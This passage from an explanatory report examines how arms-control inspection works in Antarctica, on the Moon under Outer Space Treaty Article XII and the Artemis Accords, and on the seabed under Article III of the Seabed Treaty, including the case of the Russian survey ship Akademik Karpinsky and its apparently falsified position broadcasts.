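A host government could withhold the documents in the last column, since Article VII does not mention them, or it could provide a fake log. Inspectors who visit for a few hours also can't tell what an antenna does for the rest of the year.

Even if inspectors proved that a station was receiving images for an army, they would still have to decide whether this broke the treaty, since receiving data doesn't closely resemble any of the examples in Article I. The official who led the 2020 US inspection reads that article broadly and might find a breach where another lawyer would not. No court could settle the matter unless every state in the dispute agreed.

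### Warnings of hidden military use, and the reply

Those who warn of hidden military use start from these limits, arguing that states wrote the inspection system to deal with bases and bombs, and that a state can now gain a military advantage from equipment it openly describes as scientific. Much of this concern is about China's station on Inexpressible Island. American inspectors arrived there without warning in 2020, and their leader later wrote for CSIS about the worry over dual-use technology. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, questions more broadly whether Antarctic law is adequate for new security risks.

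The warning is sound about what inspectors can detect, but weaker as evidence that anyone is cheating. China's ability to use a dish for military purposes does not show that it does so, and the same suspicion applies to ground stations run by the United States and its allies. If every dual-use object counted as a sign of militarisation, nearly every large station would appear to be in breach of the treaty.

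The usual reply is that inspection was never meant to prove innocence. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, written when China opened its Inexpressible Island station in 2024, argued that inspection builds "mutual assurance". Each government gets a fair indication that others are keeping to the rules, and so has less reason to fear that they are gaining an advantage by cheating. The commentary recommended more joint inspections, a regular programme of planned visits and a review of what the checklists cover.

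Press and McGee make a similar case. They acknowledge the criticism that inspectors can't detect dual-use technology or "covert militarisation", but explicitly decline to debate it. This leaves a gap in their argument, because an inspection should reassure other governments only to the extent that it could have exposed cheating.

A government should take less comfort from a clean inspection when inspectors were less likely to discover a forbidden activity. Let *p* be the chance, before a visit, that a station hides such an activity, and *d* the chance that inspectors would discover it if it did. If they find nothing, the chance that the activity is there falls to *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10 per cent. For a missile site, *d* might be 90 per cent, and a clean visit would lower the chance to about 1 per cent. For a military link hidden in a scientific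 antenna, *d* might be only 10 per cent, and a clean visit would lower the chance to about 9 per cent.

Inspections can still provide some reassurance. If inspectors can rule out large weapons, governments need not respond to rumours by building their own, and anything still hidden has to be small or look like science. A host that wants to be trusted can also go further than the treaty requires, by opening its antenna records or letting foreign scientists work at the station all year. Those scientists would learn far more about how people use a telescope than inspectors who stay for a few hours. Refusing such access would not prove a breach, but it would give other governments a better reason to watch the host.

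Reviewing the checklists, as the Lowy Institute contributors suggest, would be an easy first step. Inspectors could record which satellites an antenna serves, who pays for it and where the data go. A government could give false answers, but it would have to keep them consistent with satellite images and the findings of later inspections. A planned programme of visits would be less likely to detect a breach if hosts knew the schedule.

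### The Akademik Karpinsky

All these difficulties arise at places inspectors are entitled to enter, but inspectors had no right to board the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, a Russian survey ship. It belongs to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company, and carries airguns, which send sound pulses into the seabed so that scientists or prospectors can map the rock beneath.

In May 2026, Russia told the Hiroshima meeting that during its 2024–25 season the ship had carried out geophysical work between the Amundsen and Ross seas, and in the Bellingshausen Sea. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, compared this account with the ship's automatic broadcasts of its identity and location, which ships send mainly to avoid collisions. Some 4,800 broadcasts between May 2024 and December 2025 placed the ship only in St Petersburg, about 18,500 kilometres from where Russia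 says it was working.

The Estonian Navy told Daily Maverick in December 2025 that, according to its surveillance data, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. This contradicts Russia's report. Daily Maverick concludes that the ship faked its position and deceived the navy as well. That is the most likely explanation, because Russia had little reason to invent a voyage that would embarrass it. An Estonian maritime official had also confirmed that an earlier signal placing the ship in Tallinn in September 2024 was false.

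In 2026, after Daily Maverick asked Rosgeo to respond to its findings, the ship's broadcast track showed it moving at 97 knots (about 180 kilometres an hour), Walters (2026) reported in *Hold my vodka*. No survey ship can move that fast, so the data were wrong. Walters suggests that the questions may have prompted the change, but the timing does not prove it. Interference with satellite navigation, which is common in the eastern Baltic, can also produce such tracks.

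Russia says the work is research, which matters because Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Russia listed its methods as seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity measurements and echo sounding. These are ordinary tools of marine geology, which scientists use to study how continents broke apart and how ice sheets moved.

The operator's records make this defence harder to accept. At a 2019 meeting in St Petersburg, its staff and associates discussed a survey of the same area, using the same methods, to assess the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its surrounding seas. Daily Maverick also found nearly 20 references to the area's oil, gas or mineral potential in the operator's expedition diaries since 2018. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic politics at the University of Canterbury, calls the work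 prospecting. The protocol doesn't define where research ends and prospecting begins, so Russia can call a survey science even if the results would help an oil company.

Hiding the ship's position is also inconclusive evidence. It counts against Russia, because open research gives no reason to falsify a ship's location. But the United States had sanctioned the ship in February 2024, which gave its owners a reason to conceal its movements even if the survey was lawful.

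Inspectors could have done little about any of this. They have a right to board a ship only where it loads or unloads, and a survey ship can spend a whole season at sea without doing either. The 1995 checklist for ships has an entry on the environmental monitoring of seismic surveys, but inspectors would need the master's consent to fill it in at sea. If they had known where to look, they could have flown over the ship and photographed it towing its equipment, but the photographs would not have shown why it was there.

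Daily Maverick's complaint is about minerals, but a ship gathering military information could exploit the same gap. For example, detailed seabed maps help submarines navigate, and the echo sounders that produce them are standard scientific equipment.

Advance notice should partly make up for the lack of access. Article VII(5) requires states to give notice of their expeditions, but the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat cannot enforce this. In March 2025 Daily Maverick asked the secretariat why the Karpinsky had disappeared from one list of planned voyages and then reappeared on another. Albert Lluberas, then its executive secretary, nonetheless replied that advance notification was voluntary and depended on the states.

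The best chance to examine such a ship may come before it enters the treaty area. The Karpinsky has sailed to Antarctica through Cape Town and South American ports, where the local government can board a foreign ship under its own law and the general rules on shipping. It can also refuse the ship fuel. Neither step requires the consent of the ship's master or of Russia, though the government would have to be willing to quarrel with Russia over it.

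## Who may visit a station on the Moon, and would safety zones keep visitors out?

Any party to the Outer Space Treaty may send representatives to another party's station on the Moon, but it must give notice and discuss the visit with the host. Nobody has used this right because nobody has built a station on the Moon yet. The United States first proposed a rule much closer to the Antarctic one, but gave up part of it in 1966 to win Soviet agreement. About sixty governments now endorse safety zones around lunar activities. The right to visit would still apply, but a reluctant host could use a safety zone as a reason for delay.

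### The American and Soviet drafts

The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted draft treaties on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space, according to the State Department history printed with the *Outer Space Treaty*.

Article 6 of the American draft closely followed the Antarctic inspection clause. It would have opened all areas of celestial bodies, and every station, installation and vehicle on them, "at all times" to representatives of other states active there. The Soviet draft had no such article and provided only for "free access to all regions of celestial bodies". The United Nations recorded on 13 July that one delegate thought this wording narrowed the gap between the texts. The gap was still wide, because a right of access to a region does not include a right to enter the stations in it.

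When talks opened in Geneva in July, the Soviet delegation accepted Article 6 with three changes. It wanted to delete "all areas", which another article would cover, and to delete "at all times". It also wanted visits to take place on a basis of reciprocity and at a time both sides had agreed. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, accepted the first change. He said that removing "at all times" and requiring agreement on timing would frustrate the right of access, and that the Antarctic rule had caused no difficulties. The Soviet delegate, Morozov, said his changes were only a matter of drafting.

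On 3 August, Morozov said he could not accept a right to visit unless the treaty specified how states would exercise it, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966). Goldberg replied that requiring prior agreement implied "a sort of veto".

The next day Britain warned that insisting on a specific agreement about timing could defeat open access. Mongolia supported Moscow. Delegates had already agreed that a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches, and Mongolia argued that it was consistent with this for the state to agree on when foreigners could visit them (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting*, 1966). But a state can keep jurisdiction over a building and still promise in a treaty to let others in, as the Antarctic claimants had done.

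Italy and Japan each proposed a compromise. Italy's would have allowed "free, immediate access", provided that the timing did not endanger the crew or disrupt the installation. Japan's would have kept "at all times" but required visitors to take every precaution against interfering with normal work. In September, when the talks moved to New York, the United States borrowed from both in a new text that dropped "at all times", included reciprocity and required advance notice so that the two sides could consult. Goldberg told the other delegates that this met the main Soviet objections, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966).

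The United States had given up unannounced visits, but the stations would still be open. *Russian Demand On Space Shots*, a newspaper report from that week, overstated the change by reporting that the United States no longer insisted on open access to all stations and vehicles.

The Soviet Union then held up the treaty over tracking stations. It wanted any country that hosted one for American spacecraft to offer Moscow the same facilities, and Morozov complained that the United States had such arrangements with 23 countries. By December the two sides had agreed that countries would only have to consider Soviet requests. Article XII went into the treaty as the Americans had rewritten it.

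### What each phrase covers

Article XII applies to "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles", including those owned by companies. Under Article VI, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must supervise them. A company could not keep foreign representatives out by arguing that its station was private property.

The article does not cover anything in orbit, so a lander becomes open to visitors when it touches down, but the spacecraft above it does not. India suggested adding a reference to outer space in case states one day built platforms there, but other delegations showed no interest.

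Visitors must be "representatives of other States Parties". Unlike Antarctic observers, they need not be nationals of the state that sends them. A country without a rocket could therefore ask an ally's astronaut to act for it, which may be the only way most countries could use the article. The American draft would have let only states active on celestial bodies make visits, but the final text has no such limit.

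It is less clear whether a robot can be a representative. The word suggests a person, and a host could reasonably object to a foreign rover entering its station. But a state could send a rover to look at the station from outside without relying on Article XII, because Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

"Reciprocity" caused the most confusion in 1966. Delegates feared that a host could use it to keep people out in several ways:

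- A host that had never asked to visit anyone might claim that it owed nobody a visit.
- It might turn away a state that had no station to open in return.
- If it had five stations and the visitor had one, it might open only one of the five.

Goldberg offered a narrower meaning. If one state refuses another a visit, the second may refuse the first in return, but a state that has never asked for a visit must still admit others. On this reading, a country with no lunar station can send representatives, because it has refused nobody. Goldberg said he would accept the word "reciprocity" if everyone shared his interpretation. The Soviet delegation never adequately defined it, so only one of the treaty's two main authors had explained the condition. Goldberg's reading is still the best available, since the treaty opens space to all countries whatever their level of development.

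The requirement to give "reasonable advance notice" places little burden on visitors from Earth, who could not arrive by surprise because the flight takes about three days and other governments can track the launch. It matters more for visitors from a nearby station, who could otherwise drive over in an hour.

A host can most easily resist a visit by invoking the "appropriate consultations" and "maximum precautions" that follow, which are meant to protect safety and normal operations. It can describe almost anything it does as a normal operation, and it can argue that the safest precaution is to refuse the visit.

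### Can the host refuse?

The drafting history is evidence against a right to veto visits. The Soviet Union asked for a rule that both sides must agree on the time of each visit, but the final text requires only consultation. Drafters could make inspection depend on consent when they wanted to, as they did four years later in the Seabed Treaty, which provided for inspection only "as may be agreed".

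Goldberg took the same view before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1967. He said that the duty to give notice did not let the host veto a visit. He also explained why the Antarctic wording had not suited the Moon, where crews would depend on an unbroken oxygen supply, need to conserve their life-support systems and find surface travel difficult. The United States would not want a Soviet visit that put American astronauts' lives at risk. He added that for the foreseeable future it would be "immensely difficult" to do anything forbidden on the Moon without being detected.

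The last point explains why Washington could make the concession. If it expected to detect a weapons site from a distance, it did not need to visit without warning.

Goldberg was defending a treaty he had negotiated, and his explanation to American senators does not bind Russia or China. A later American study of the law on building solar power stations in space, *SPS International Agreements* (1978), supports his view indirectly. It concluded that a state that asks for consultation under Article IX, because it fears interference from another state's project, cannot veto that project. Article XII also uses the word "consultation", so it is unlikely to let a host veto a visit.

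A host can still postpone a visit. Most delegations in 1966 accepted that it should be able to turn visitors away at a bad moment, such as during a repair to the air supply. The treaty does not limit how often a host may do this or require it to offer another date, and no court has automatic power to hear a complaint. So although a host cannot lawfully refuse every visit, it can delay for a long time before anyone could show that it was refusing.

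### The Moon Agreement's stronger clause

Thirteen years later, states wrote a better inspection article into the Moon Agreement, but hardly any of them joined it. The agreement opened for signature in December 1979, after the General Assembly had endorsed it, according to the United Nations' *Peaceful uses of outer space*. Under Article 15, the explicit purpose of visits is to let each party assure itself that the others are complying. The article keeps the rules on notice, consultation and precautions but drops reciprocity.

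| | American draft, 1966 | Soviet amendments, 1966 | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Moon Agreement, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may visit | States active on celestial bodies | States active on celestial bodies | Any party | Any party, alone, with another's help or through the United Nations |
| When | At all times | When both sides agree | After reasonable notice and consultation | After reasonable notice and consultation |
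| Reciprocity | Not a condition | A condition | A condition | Not a condition |
| After a suspicion | No steps in the article | No steps in the article | No steps in the article | Consultation without delay, then other peaceful means |

Without the reciprocity clause, a host could not turn away a country because it had no station of its own. Article 15 also borrows a consultation procedure from the Seabed Treaty. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations, which the other party must begin without delay and any other party may join. The UN Secretary-General then receives the results.

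The Moon Agreement may also open stations in lunar orbit to visitors. Article 1 defines "the Moon" to include orbits around it, so the right to visit in Article 15 would apply there too, although visitors would need a spacecraft that could dock with the station.

Only 17 states are parties to the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. Many governments disliked the agreement's plan for an international system to govern mining on the Moon, and that dispute, though unrelated to inspection, limited the reach of the inspection article. The stronger clause binds none of the countries likely to build a lunar station soon.

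### Has anyone ever asked to visit?

No state is known to have requested or made a visit under Article XII. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and none of their six stays lasted much more than three days. The Soviet Union could not have sent anyone to visit them. Since 1972, only robots have landed.

Smith's *Artículo XII* is a phrase-by-phrase legal commentary on the article, with a section on "analogous state practice". Lawyers interpreting the article have only analogies to work with. Antarctic inspections show how hosts and visitors behave under a similar rule, but a polar station can house and feed unexpected guests far more easily than a lunar one could.

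The nearest thing to a lunar inspection took place in November 1969, when the crew of Apollo 12 walked to Surveyor 3, a robot that had landed two years earlier. They photographed it, cut off parts and brought them home for study. Both craft were American, so the visit did not fall under Article XII. It shows that people can learn a lot from an object on the Moon if its owner lets them take it apart, but Article XII gives visitors no right to do that.

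States have also had little reason to ask for a visit. An American satellite has photographed other countries' landing sites from lunar orbit since 2009, and a small robot with a camera and a drill is little cause for alarm. The article has gone unused for nearly sixty years because there has been nothing to visit, so its disuse is not evidence of whether hosts would honour it.

This could change within a decade. The United States aims to land astronauts again in 2028, and China plans to land its first by 2030. Both are interested in sites near the south pole, where some ridges are in sunlight for most of the year and nearby craters may hold ice. There are few such ridges, so the two countries could end up close to each other.

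### What is a safety zone?

In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space. The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. Section 11 introduces the safety zone, an area around a lunar activity in which others are asked to notify and coordinate. It is based on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to show due regard for one another and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

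A government sets up a zone by announcing it. It should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it sets up, changes or ends a zone. The zone's size should reflect the activity and rest on accepted science and engineering, and any signatory may ask for the reasons behind it. The zone should end when the activity ends.

Other signatories promise to respect reasonable zones. Before operating inside one, they are to notify and coordinate with the government that declared it. Section 11 does not require them to stay out or give the declaring government power to refuse them. It also commits every signatory to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies and the other provisions of the Outer Space Treaty, including Article XII. No signatory is known to have declared a lunar safety zone yet.

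### How large would a zone be?

The best reason for a large safety zone is that a landing spacecraft's exhaust scatters dust. The Moon has no air to slow the grains, so they fly until they hit something. Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, and the parts of Surveyor 3 that the crew brought home showed that the landing had sandblasted it.

Dust from a landing sets no natural boundary for a safety zone, because the distance a grain travels depends heavily on its speed. On level ground, a grain that leaves at speed *v* and angle *θ* travels about *v*² sin 2*θ* ÷ *g*, where *g* is lunar gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared. Films of the Apollo landings show the dust leaving in a low, flat sheet, so the figures here assume an angle of three degrees. At 100 metres per second the grain lands about 650 metres away, and at 300 metres per second about 6 kilometres away. At 1 kilometre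 per second it would travel about 100 kilometres, allowing for the curve of the Moon's surface.

The finest grains may go faster still, because the exhaust that carries them leaves the engine at around 3 kilometres per second. A zone wide enough to protect a station from every grain would have to cover much of the Moon, so governments will have to decide how much damage they can tolerate. In 2011 NASA recommended that spacecraft land at least 2 kilometres from the Apollo sites. A circle of that radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, enough to include all of a small sunlit ridge. Heavier landers would justify a wider circle, while a paved landing pad or a bank of soil could make a smaller one safe.

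Dust justifies restrictions on landing, but not on driving or walking, because a visitor who lands well away and arrives by rover throws up very little. A zone meant only to protect equipment would therefore set different limits for different activities: a wide one for landings, a smaller one for digging or for radio transmitters near a sensitive telescope, and perhaps a few dozen metres for a vehicle near a solar panel. A government that applied one large limit to everyone would be restricting visitors for reasons beyond protecting its equipment.

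### A visit to a polar station

Suppose one state has a station on a ridge near the Moon's south pole, with four people, a landing pad and a small nuclear reactor. It has declared a safety zone with a radius of 5 kilometres. Images from orbit show a new structure, which the state describes as a laser for sending data to Earth. A second state suspects that the laser could also dazzle satellites, and asks to visit.

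The second state sends a note 90 days ahead, naming two astronauts and a landing date. The host replies that a cargo ship is due that week and offers a date three weeks later. So far both have acted as Article XII intends, because the visitor gave notice and the host used the consultation to reschedule the visit rather than refuse it.

The host and the visitors next have to agree on where the visitors will land. A landing site 6 kilometres from the station is outside the safety zone, and a rover travelling at 10 kilometres an hour can cover the distance in 36 minutes. Apollo 17's crew drove farther than that from their lander in 1972. The visitors still have to enter the zone to reach the station, so they tell the host their route, and the host marks the places where they would damage cables or come too close to the reactor.

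Getting inside is harder, because the visitors' suits may not fit the host's airlock connections, and lunar dust on the suits can foul seals and irritate lungs. Oxygen is a minor problem. One person uses about 0.84 kilograms a day, so two visitors would need just over half a kilogram for an eight-hour visit. The host would worry more that the visitors' rover might break down, leaving the station to keep six people alive with supplies for four. Article V of the treaty would require the host to help. The visitors could meet this concern by bringing a reserve of air, water and food.

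Once there, visitors can look at the laser, photograph it and estimate its power from its size and cooling equipment. They have no express right to read its operating records, take it apart or have the host switch it on. Like an Antarctic inspector looking at a satellite dish, they might leave knowing what the laser could do but not what the host uses it for.

Suppose the host keeps postponing. It cites the cargo ship, then a solar storm, then an airlock fault, and after a year it has still not offered a firm date. Each reason could be true. The second state can ask for evidence of the fault, offer to inspect only from outside, or propose that an astronaut from a third country go instead. If the host rejects all of these, the second state has good grounds to call the delays a refusal. On Goldberg's reading of reciprocity, it could then close its own stations to the host, though that threat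 is useful only if it has stations the host wants to see.

It could also send a rover to look from the edge of the ridge. If both states have signed the Artemis Accords, the visiting state should coordinate before entering the zone, and it can ask the host to justify the 5 kilometres. If the visiting state has not signed, the zone itself does not bind it, but it still owes the host due regard under Article IX and must consult if it expects to cause harmful interference. A host with something to hide would surely claim that a slow rover with a camera is harmful, but that claim would be hard to support.

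This matters because the most likely dispute is between the United States, which leads the Accords, and China, which has not signed them. Even the consultations could be awkward, because American law has barred NASA since 2011 from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it meets special conditions. Diplomats might therefore have to arrange a visit that engineers would normally plan.

### Do safety zones amount to ownership?

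Critics of safety zones cite Article II of the *Outer Space Treaty*, which forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by "use or occupation" or in any other way. They argue that a government can in practice take possession of a ridge without formally claiming it, by arriving first, building on the only sunlit ground and requiring everyone else to coordinate with it. The zone is supposed to be temporary, but a station may operate for thirty years, and its owner could then replace it. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, who then ran Russia's space agency, compared the American approach to the invasion of Iraq.

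Defenders of safety zones reply that the text creates no right to exclude visitors. A signatory that declares a zone is telling others where it is working and asking them to contact it before they arrive, which Article IX arguably requires anyway. Without such notices, one country could land on another's experiment by mistake. Defenders can also point to the law of the sea, which lets coastal states declare safety zones of up to 500 metres around offshore platforms even where they don't own the water.

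The comparison with the sea is only partly useful. A coastal state has recognised rights over the resources near its shore, and treaty law limits the size of its safety zones. No state has similar rights on the Moon, and the Accords set no maximum size for safety zones there. The comparison would be much stronger if governments agreed on a size limit for each kind of activity.

American officials have voiced the critics' fear, at least about rivals. In the summer of 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar reactor. He warned in the directive that the first country to place a reactor on the Moon could declare a "keep-out zone" and hinder American plans. Defenders of the Accords say that safety zones are not keep-out zones. The warning suggests that NASA doubts other governments would observe the difference, and those governments may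 well have the same doubt about the United States.

The defenders are right about the wording. A zone that requires only notice and coordination does not appropriate territory, and it fits easily with Article XII, which already requires both. In practice, though, a zone could still keep visitors out, as the critics warn, because the host decides how large it is, what counts as coordination and whether a visitor's plan is safe. An early visit between rivals would do more to settle the matter than further argument about the text. If a host allowed a rival to visit inside its zone, later hosts would find it harder to treat their own zones as closed.

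### The rival projects and the UN talks

More than sixty governments had signed the Artemis Accords by early 2026. They meet to discuss how to avoid interfering with one another, but they have not agreed on standard sizes for safety zones.

China and Russia are planning an International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole. They announced the partnership in 2021 and aim to finish a basic version, with a nuclear power plant, by about 2035. About a dozen other countries have joined, including Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. The partners' public plans describe what they will build and when, but have no provision like Section 11 on how close others may come. But China, Russia and the United States are all bound by Article XII, so each side already has a right to ask to visit the other's future station.

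Thailand and Senegal have joined both groups and could be useful intermediaries if one side wanted a visitor whom the other would trust.

All three large space powers take part in talks at the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. One working group there is drafting principles on the use of space resources, and a separate team is studying how states should consult one another about lunar activities. Both are due to finish in 2027. They operate by consensus, so any member can block a rule. Neither has yet agreed on a procedure for visits or a limit on safety zones.

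A more modest proposal is about what states should report. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to disclose the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". In 1966, the United States wanted this reporting to be mandatory, while the Soviet Union wanted it to be voluntary. The International Institute of Space Law, in a submission to the committee's legal subcommittee (IISL 2026), interprets the "nature" of an activity as its type or purpose, such as research, commerce or building infrastructure. It adds that infrastructure must respect the ban on military bases and weapons tests.

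If states reported in that way, a visitor to the polar station would have a written account of the laser's purpose beforehand and could compare the laser with it. Antarctic inspectors already use advance notices like this, though governments don't always file them.

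## How is the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed verified?

Under Article III of the Seabed Treaty, states verify the ban mainly by observation. If an installation's owner is known, they can inspect it only by agreement. The Soviet Union first proposed a right to visit every installation, and the United States refused. Canada and other coastal states then persuaded the two powers to add several steps to a very short verification clause. There is no public record of any state going beyond the first step, observation.

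### Two opposite drafts

The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 18 March 1969, and the text is in the 1969 annual report of the negotiating body, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. Article 1 would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles. Article 2 would have opened "all installations and structures" there to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet delegation took this access provision from the Outer Space Treaty, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

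The American draft of 22 May banned much less, covering only fixed nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms, though it applied from three miles offshore. Parties would "remain free to observe" one another's activities, which they could already do on the high seas, and would consult if observation left questions unanswered. A conference after five years would consider whether the treaty needed stronger procedures.

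The United States had pressed for open access in Antarctica and on the Moon, and the Soviet Union had weakened the lunar clause. The two governments switched positions on the seabed, where the United States had more to hide.

### Why the United States refused access

Since the 1950s, the US Navy had been laying lines of underwater microphones on the ocean floor, connected by cable to listening stations on shore. The network, called SOSUS, tracked Soviet submarines and remained officially secret until 1991. The Soviet draft treaty would have banned it. FAS reports that the United States considered such systems essential to its defence, and the Arms Control Association says this is why the United States opposed full demilitarisation.

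Even under a narrower ban, the Soviet inspection clause would have been a problem. Soviet visitors to an array would have learned where it was and perhaps what it could hear, which would have helped submarine crews avoid it.

In public, the United States argued instead that rules written for the Moon, where no state claimed jurisdiction, wouldn't suit a seabed full of competing claims and commercial work. It also said that looking for every kind of weapon would make verification almost impossible.

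James Leonard, the American delegate, explained on 16 October that "access" could mean either going close to an installation, which a state could already do if it did not interfere, or having a right to enter it or open equipment. He objected only to the second, which he called impractical and unnecessary. At a depth of 1,000 metres, the water pressure is about a hundred times atmospheric pressure at the surface, so an inspector who opened the wrong hatch could destroy the installation and kill the people inside.

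Leonard thought entry was unnecessary because a useful nuclear force on the seabed would need large structures, unusual engineering and many support ships, all of which other countries would notice. Lord Chalfont, speaking for Britain, added that no government would leave nuclear weapons on the ocean floor without guards and regular maintenance.

This is convincing for a row of missile launchers but much less so for a single nuclear mine, which the United States agreed the treaty would ban. A nuclear mine needs no large structure and might look like a conventional one from outside. India's delegate, Husain, asked how anyone could verify the ban if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let others into its installations. The United States answered, in effect, that one or two hidden weapons would not be worth the risk of breaking the treaty.

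### Canada's working paper

On 7 October 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft treaty. It gave each party a right "to verify" activities that raised doubts, using its own means or another party's help, and required states to consult. It did not define "verify" or specify what would happen if consultation failed.

Canada replied the next day with a working paper, CCD/270, which set out a sequence of steps. A state would observe first, then consult. If it was still not satisfied, it would give notice that it intended to request an inspection, and the other side would undertake to grant "such access as may be required". If the other side did not cooperate, the UN Security Council could ask it to. This came close to challenge inspection, in which one state demands an inspection because it suspects another of a breach. The Canadian delegate, George Ignatieff, described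 access as a last resort, but said the right to verify would not be credible without it.

Under the paper's scheme, a country that could not reach the ocean floor could ask another party for help, or ask the UN Secretary-General to arrange for a technically competent state to investigate. The country that asked could send an official along, and would pay for the investigation unless the investigators found evidence of a breach.

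Finally, Canada wanted to protect coastal states' rights over their continental shelves, the shallower seabed next to their coasts. Under a 1958 convention, only the coastal state may exploit the shelf's resources or license others to do so. Canada wanted the coastal state to receive notice and a chance to take part before anyone began verification on its shelf. Ordinary observation from a passing ship or aircraft would need no notice.

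Brazil had made a similar proposal in August. It warned that a coastal state might not know what foreigners were doing on its shelf, or be able to tell whether their activities were legal. Italy wanted international machinery for verification, while Czechoslovakia thought a special body would be expensive and unnecessary. The United Nations' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* groups the demands into shelf rights, participation in verification and international machinery.

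Leonard rejected special procedures for the continental shelf, saying that they would restrict freedom of the high seas and that nobody could exploit a seabed in an hour or two with "a ghost ship in the night". He was right about extracting oil, but a single ship can survey for it, as the Akademik Karpinsky has apparently done off Antarctica, and a foreign government could describe such a survey as verification.

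### Which demands reached Article III?

The two powers made concessions in stages. Their revised draft of 30 October 1969 added the right to go to the Security Council, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. Another text in April 1970 added inspection by agreement and a role for states in the region. Leonard said this text accepted everything in a second Canadian paper except international procedures and the Secretary-General's help. Canada had already softened that second paper, and Nigeria complained that it gave coastal states weaker rights on their continental shelves than the first had. The final text restored a brief reference to procedures within the United Nations.

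| Demand | Canada's first paper, October 1969 | Article III as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspect installation | The owner undertakes to give the access required | Only as the states concerned agree, if the owner is known |
| Notice to the coastal state | Before any check on its shelf beyond ordinary observation | None before observation; all parties receive notice if doubts persist after consultation |
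| A part in the checks | The coastal state may join | The coastal state and other parties in the region may join the consultations and later steps |
| Help for states without deep-sea technology | From another party, or arranged by the UN Secretary-General | From another party, or through UN procedures that the treaty does not set up |
| Cost | The state that asks pays, unless investigators find evidence of a breach | No rule |
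| Shelf rights | Due regard for them | Due regard for them |
| Final appeal | Security Council | Security Council |

Coastal states did fairly well on participation, but Canada lost its most important demand, the owner's undertaking to give access.

The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, as FAS reports. El Salvador and Peru voted against, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries claimed waters out to 200 miles, so they found it hard to accept a treaty that let foreigners check the seabed more than twelve miles from shore.

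### What coastal states declared for themselves

Some governments used declarations to claim what they had failed to get into the treaty's text. Yugoslavia declared on ratifying that states must notify a coastal state before observing activities on its continental shelf, which the treaty does not require. Canada declared on ratifying that Article III did not limit a coastal state's right to inspect or remove any weapon or installation on its shelf. India claimed a right to destroy such objects as well, and said that other countries could not use its shelf for military purposes.

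A declaration of this kind shows how a government interprets the treaty, but it can't impose new duties on the other parties. The Indian and Canadian declarations could still matter in a crisis, because they cover more than nuclear weapons. For example, India could cite its declaration to justify removing a foreign listening array, even though the Seabed Treaty allows such arrays.

The first review conference, in 1977, avoided choosing between these views. It said in its final document that the verification clause did not limit rights under international law, including both the freedom of the high seas and the rights of coastal states.

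### An object 40 miles offshore

Suppose a coastal state's fisheries ship uses sonar to detect a steel cylinder 12 metres long, 300 metres down and 40 nautical miles from shore. The ban applies because the cylinder is beyond the twelve-mile zone.

**Observation.** The ship lowers a camera, which shows a cable leading out to sea but no markings. The crew may watch for as long as they like but may not cut the cable or open the casing.

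Observers are unlikely to find out whether an object on the seabed contains a nuclear weapon. One metre of water weakens even fairly penetrating gamma rays (about 1 million electronvolts) roughly a thousandfold. A radiation detector would therefore have to be almost against the object's casing, and the treaty does not say whether putting it there would count as interference.

Nothing identifies the cylinder's owner, so the coastal state must ask the other treaty parties, both in the region and elsewhere, who owns it. Suppose a naval power replies that the cylinder is a research instrument.

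**Consultation.** The two governments must now consult, and neighbouring parties may join. The owner could provide drawings, photographs taken before it laid the cylinder, and some of the data the instrument has collected. If these match the camera's images, that may settle the matter.

If the coastal state still has doubts, it notifies all parties, and the states concerned try to agree on further inspection. The owner might let a remotely operated vehicle hold a detector against the casing, or might raise the cylinder while foreign officials watch.

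The cylinder's owner might also refuse every option. The cylinder could be part of a submarine-detection array, which is legal but secret, so a refusal would not prove a breach. This is the main weakness of Article III, because an owner with a legal secret has the same reason to refuse as an owner with a nuclear weapon. Canada's first paper would have required both to give access.

If the states agree on a check and complete it, the coastal state must send a report to all parties. If the owner refuses every check, the article does not strictly require a report, but the coastal state could still circulate its evidence.

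The coastal state can take a serious question to the UN Security Council, where it needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If the owner is a permanent member, it can probably block any action. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but permanent members have rarely followed that rule. The rule also does not apply to votes on enforcement.

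If no one admitted to owning the cylinder, the coastal state could inspect it without anyone's agreement. This gives an owner a good reason to answer, because it risks losing control of its equipment if it stays silent.

An owner outside the treaty has no duty to answer or consult. France, for example, has never joined. A little over 90 states have. *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, on the educational website Atomic Archive, comes close with 87 parties, but NTI's *Seabed Treaty* page lists 169 ratifications.

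### Who could observe the sea floor in 1971, and who can now?

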